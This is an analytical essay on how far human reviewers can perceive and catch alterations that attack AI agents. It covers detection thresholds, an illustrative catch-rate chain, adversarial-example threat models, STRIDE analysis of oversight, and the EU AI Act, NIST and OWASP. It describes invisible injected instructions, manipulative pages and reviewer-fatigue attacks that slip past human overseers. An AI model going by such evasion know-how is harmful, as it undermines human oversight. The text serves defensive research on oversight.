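Measuring perceptual limits also helps determine who is to blame when oversight fails. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they could not have prevented. Google, for instance, holds users responsible for what its browser agent does. If measurements show that nobody could have read some text on the display the product provided, its maker can hardly blame the user for missing it.

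A number can also create false confidence. The SSIM cutoff of 0.985 apparently came from research on image compression, and many researchers used pixel norms because other papers used them. Both can be mistaken for measurements of human sight. Stating the viewer, the display and the task along with the number would remedy this.

A more serious reply is that unseen content may be a small part of the danger. The manipulative websites on which people supervised OpenAI's Operator were legible, yet supervisors still failed almost half the time on the five harder ones. A perceptual threshold would not have helped them, and a developer can use one only to identify the problems that better supervision cannot fix.

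### Thresholds change with the screen and the viewer

Brightness, glare, distance and age all affect what a person can see, so a limit measured in a laboratory may not hold for someone working at home. Limits also differ between people, even with good equipment. In the measurements that May and Solomon compiled, one observer needed a contrast of 2.2% to detect stripes on a blank background, while two others needed only 0.23% to 0.4%.

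To handle this variation, a developer should base a claim that nobody can see a pattern on the most sensitive viewer under the best conditions, and a claim that everybody can see it on the least sensitive viewer and the worst screen. On these figures, stripes well below 0.2% are probably invisible to everyone, stripes well above 2.2% are visible to most people on a good screen, and the visibility of anything in between depends on the person.

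On a plain mid-grey background, that middle range includes stripes that differ by a single grey level, so a developer could not claim that nobody would see them. That claim is easier to make about very fine patterns and single-pixel marks.

The claim also needs a safety margin, because people sometimes detect patterns below their threshold. At a threshold of 75% correct in a two-choice task, people see the pattern on about half the trials and guess on the rest.

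### From "can be seen" to "will be caught"

A reviewer can fail at any of the five stages from display to action, and a detection threshold covers only one of them. The following figures are invented and apply to 1,000 altered pages:

| Stage | Chance, given success at all earlier stages | Pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The screen displays the alteration | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| The reviewer could detect it | 0.8 | 800 |
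| The reviewer attends to it | 0.3 | 240 |
| The reviewer recognises the problem | 0.5 | 120 |
| The reviewer acts on it | 0.9 | 108 |

The reviewer catches 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 of the alterations, or about 11%, although 80% of them are detectable.

Each figure is a conditional probability, so it applies only to the pages that got through the earlier stages. The 0.3 means that the reviewer attends to 240 of the 800 detectable alterations. A researcher who measured attention across all 1,000 pages would get 0.24 instead. Using 0.24 in the chain would count the undetectable pages twice and lower the result to 8.6%. An engineer who takes each figure from a different study can easily make this mistake.

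If a better display made every alteration detectable and the other figures stayed the same, the catch rate would rise only from 10.8% to 13.5%. Even this may be optimistic, because the 200 newly detectable alterations are probably fainter than the rest. If the reviewer attended to one in ten of them, the catch rate would be 11.7%. Keeping the old display and doubling attention from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the catch rate to 21.6%.

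If only 2% of the alterations are detectable, even the most attentive reviewer cannot catch more than 2% of them. A threshold can therefore support the claim that an alteration is invisible under the tested conditions, but not that a reviewer will catch a visible one.

Laboratory conditions also make it safer to claim that a reviewer won't see a pattern. If people who are looking for the pattern can't see it, a busy reviewer with the same screen almost certainly won't. The claim can fail if the reviewer zooms in or uses a tool that amplifies faint marks. It also covers only the altered content, so the reviewer may still notice the effect of that content, such as a large T-shirt in the cart.

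Detectability is worth measuring even though it accounts for less than three percentage points in the example. The 0.8 was an invented figure, and a developer who has never measured the real value can't know that it isn't 0.02. Training also improves detectability less than it improves the other stages, because being more careful doesn't make a letter larger on the screen.

### Attackers do not have to be subtle

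In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that most attackers need to hide their changes. They sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit and look for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that people cannot tell from the original | No compelling example found |
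| Any change that preserves the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A command to a voice assistant inside a television advertisement |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam email |
| Anything at all | An image or mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker may benefit from subtlety, for instance by going undiscovered for longer. But an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can often use an obvious one. Researchers often justify studying small changes with the example of a stop sign altered slightly to mislead self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is much easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

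An attacker may not need to alter any inputs. In the "test set attack" described by Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong. The sizing advice on the T-shirt page causes a similar failure without any attacker.

They also tested whether resistance to small changes carries over to obvious ones. One test used a leading defence for recognising handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its own pixel limit. When they altered only the background around each digit, a person could still read the digits, but the defence failed every time. In another test, they drew a single random line across the image, and it took a median of six attempts before the classifier made an error.

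Few of the systems they discussed had a person supervising them. An attacker has more reason to avoid notice when an agent asks its user to approve purchases, but still only has to avoid suspicion. For instance, a changed price in clear type may look normal. In the chain, this attack leaves detectability at almost 1 but lowers the chance of recognition. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker at a checkpoint with both face recognition and a human guard to prefer a disguise that fools both.

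Their argument is convincing against defences that work only if attackers stay below a perceptual limit, but much weaker against using the limit to describe what reviewers can see. A developer can write, "Reviewers cannot see changes of this kind on this screen, so review does not count as protection against them." That remains true if the attacker makes an obvious change instead, but the developer then needs a separate assumption about whether reviewers would recognise that change as a problem.

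### Three ways to write the assumption

A threat model can express its perceptual assumption as a limit on an image-comparison score, a detection threshold or a measured catch rate.

| Assumption | What it can establish | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score: "SSIM stays above 0.985" | How much two files differ under a fixed formula | Seconds of computing | A legible sentence in one corner can pass, while faint noise on a plain area can fail |
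| Threshold: "Viewers on this monitor, at this distance, do no better than guessing" | That reviewers with the same view cannot see certain content | A small experiment with volunteers | The reviewer has a different view, or readers mistake "detectable" for "caught" |
| Catch rate: "Reviewers stop 11% of altered pages in normal work" | How much protection review gives against the alterations tested | Many hours of reviewers' time, with new tests after major changes | The attacker uses a different alteration, or the test differs from normal work |

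A score is useful for sorting thousands of images before testing a few on people. Measures such as HDR-VDP-3 suit this better than SSIM or LPIPS because they account for the display. For a faint mark on a plain background, a model such as castleCSF can also roughly estimate the threshold without a new experiment.

Of the three, only a catch rate measures what a developer wants from a reviewer, but estimating it takes a lot of reviewing time when altered pages are rare. If attackers have altered one page in every 1,000, researchers need 100,000 page reviews to see how reviewers respond to 100 altered pages. At ten seconds each, those reviews take about 278 hours. If the reviewers catch 11 of the 100, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%.

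Researchers could alter half the pages and finish in 33 minutes, but the result would probably overstate how well the same reviewers do at work, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Planting altered pages among real ones has a milder version of the same problem, because each planted page makes alterations more common.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses testing human overseers as a way to check legal compliance. Overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode bad decisions correctly. Langer and colleagues warn that these studies require considerable resources and expertise in research with human participants, and that findings from one setting may not apply in another. It is also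 unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

An average catch rate can mislead when there is an attacker. In the study of hidden defects in code, success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. An attacker who could choose would use something like the hardest task. For security, the lowest catch rate among plausible alterations is therefore more informative than the average, though measuring it takes many more reviews.

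Developers need a catch rate to claim that human review will stop attacks, but they can rely on a perceptual threshold to claim that review offers no protection against certain content. A metric score supports neither claim unless somebody has checked it against people under similar conditions.

### The overseer as part of an IT system

Ditz and colleagues offer a framework that could include such measurements. They treat human oversight as an IT application and diagram how data moves through it. Users send inputs to the AI system, which sends operating data to the overseer. The overseer can intervene, and also passes the data to software that helps with decisions. "Users" includes other IT systems, so a website that an agent reads would probably count as a user.

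The diagram shows where data goes, but not how much of it a person takes in. It also has no separate arrow from the inputs to the overseer, so the overseer sees the inputs only if the operating data includes them. For a multimodal agent, this would be an important detail to add.

Ditz and colleagues then look for threats using a standard checklist called STRIDE, which covers spoofing (using a false identity), tampering, repudiation (doing something forbidden that nobody can trace), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Tampering is the threat closest to the perception gap. An attacker who inserts instructions into the AI system's inputs can change its behaviour without the overseer noticing, which makes the overseer's understanding of the system less accurate.

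Denial-of-service attacks could also target people. Ditz and colleagues discuss attackers who flood a network with traffic. In Turan's simulation, an attacker wore out the reviewer with harmless actions until a harmful one got through.

Their countermeasures are intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about the system's components, simulated attacks, and training that prepares overseers for phishing, threats and bribery. None of these addresses whether the overseer can see the relevant content on the screen.

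Ditz and colleagues call their list of threats a minimum and advise practitioners to estimate how easy each threat is to exploit and how much damage it could do. Measured perceptual limits could inform that estimate. If people can find only 5% of planted alterations on the overseer's screen when asked to look for them, an engineer should rate tampering as easy to exploit, regardless of the overseer's training.

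### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains no threshold, minimum text size or required detection rate. It requires developers to provide high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
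- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Several of these duties concern recognition and action, the last two stages of the chain. Detecting anomalies also depends on the earlier stages, and the Act calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools". A display on which nobody could see an important anomaly would seem not to meet that requirement. A threshold measurement could therefore be evidence that a system does not comply, but a good result would not prove that it does.

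These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union set new dates for the rules on high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in education, hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that certain EU product laws already cover. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may also limit the requirements for some products if other EU law protects people equally well. A consumer shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk.

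The duty to make people aware of automation bias is especially hard to test. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the difficulty of enforcing it. They also argue that the Act's focus on AI providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness may not be enough anyway, since participants in the coding study missed most of the hidden defects despite a warning about relying on the tests.

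Some companies may prefer a checklist to an experiment. Langer and colleagues give the example of an item that confirms there is a stop button. An auditor can check this quickly, but as Passi and Singh point out, a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

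For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second person can catch what the first misses through inattention, but not content that neither can see. With the invented figures from the chain, two people using the same kind of display would catch about 20% of alterations, compared with 11% for one, if their later mistakes were independent. Adding more reviewers could not raise the catch rate above 80%, the share of alterations that are detectable.

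### What NIST and OWASP assume about people

In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes adversarial images as "often designed to be imperceptible to humans". It then concludes that the changes must be small enough for a person to recognise the image correctly. These are different requirements, since a visible change can leave an image recognisable. The discussion of these attacks does not specify a viewer, display or threshold. It also covers attacks that anyone could see, such as black and white stickers on road signs.

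NIST's description is an adequate overview of the research, which often uses "imperceptible" just as loosely. But a developer could not use it to tell whether a reviewer would notice a particular change.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation, warns in its 2025 list of security risks for language-model applications that malicious instructions can affect a model even if people cannot perceive them. The warning is only about what is possible, so it needs no perceptual threshold. OWASP also recommends human approval for high-risk actions. If the instruction is invisible, the reviewer has to notice something wrong with the action, and a threshold for perceiving the instruction cannot be used to predict how often that will happen.
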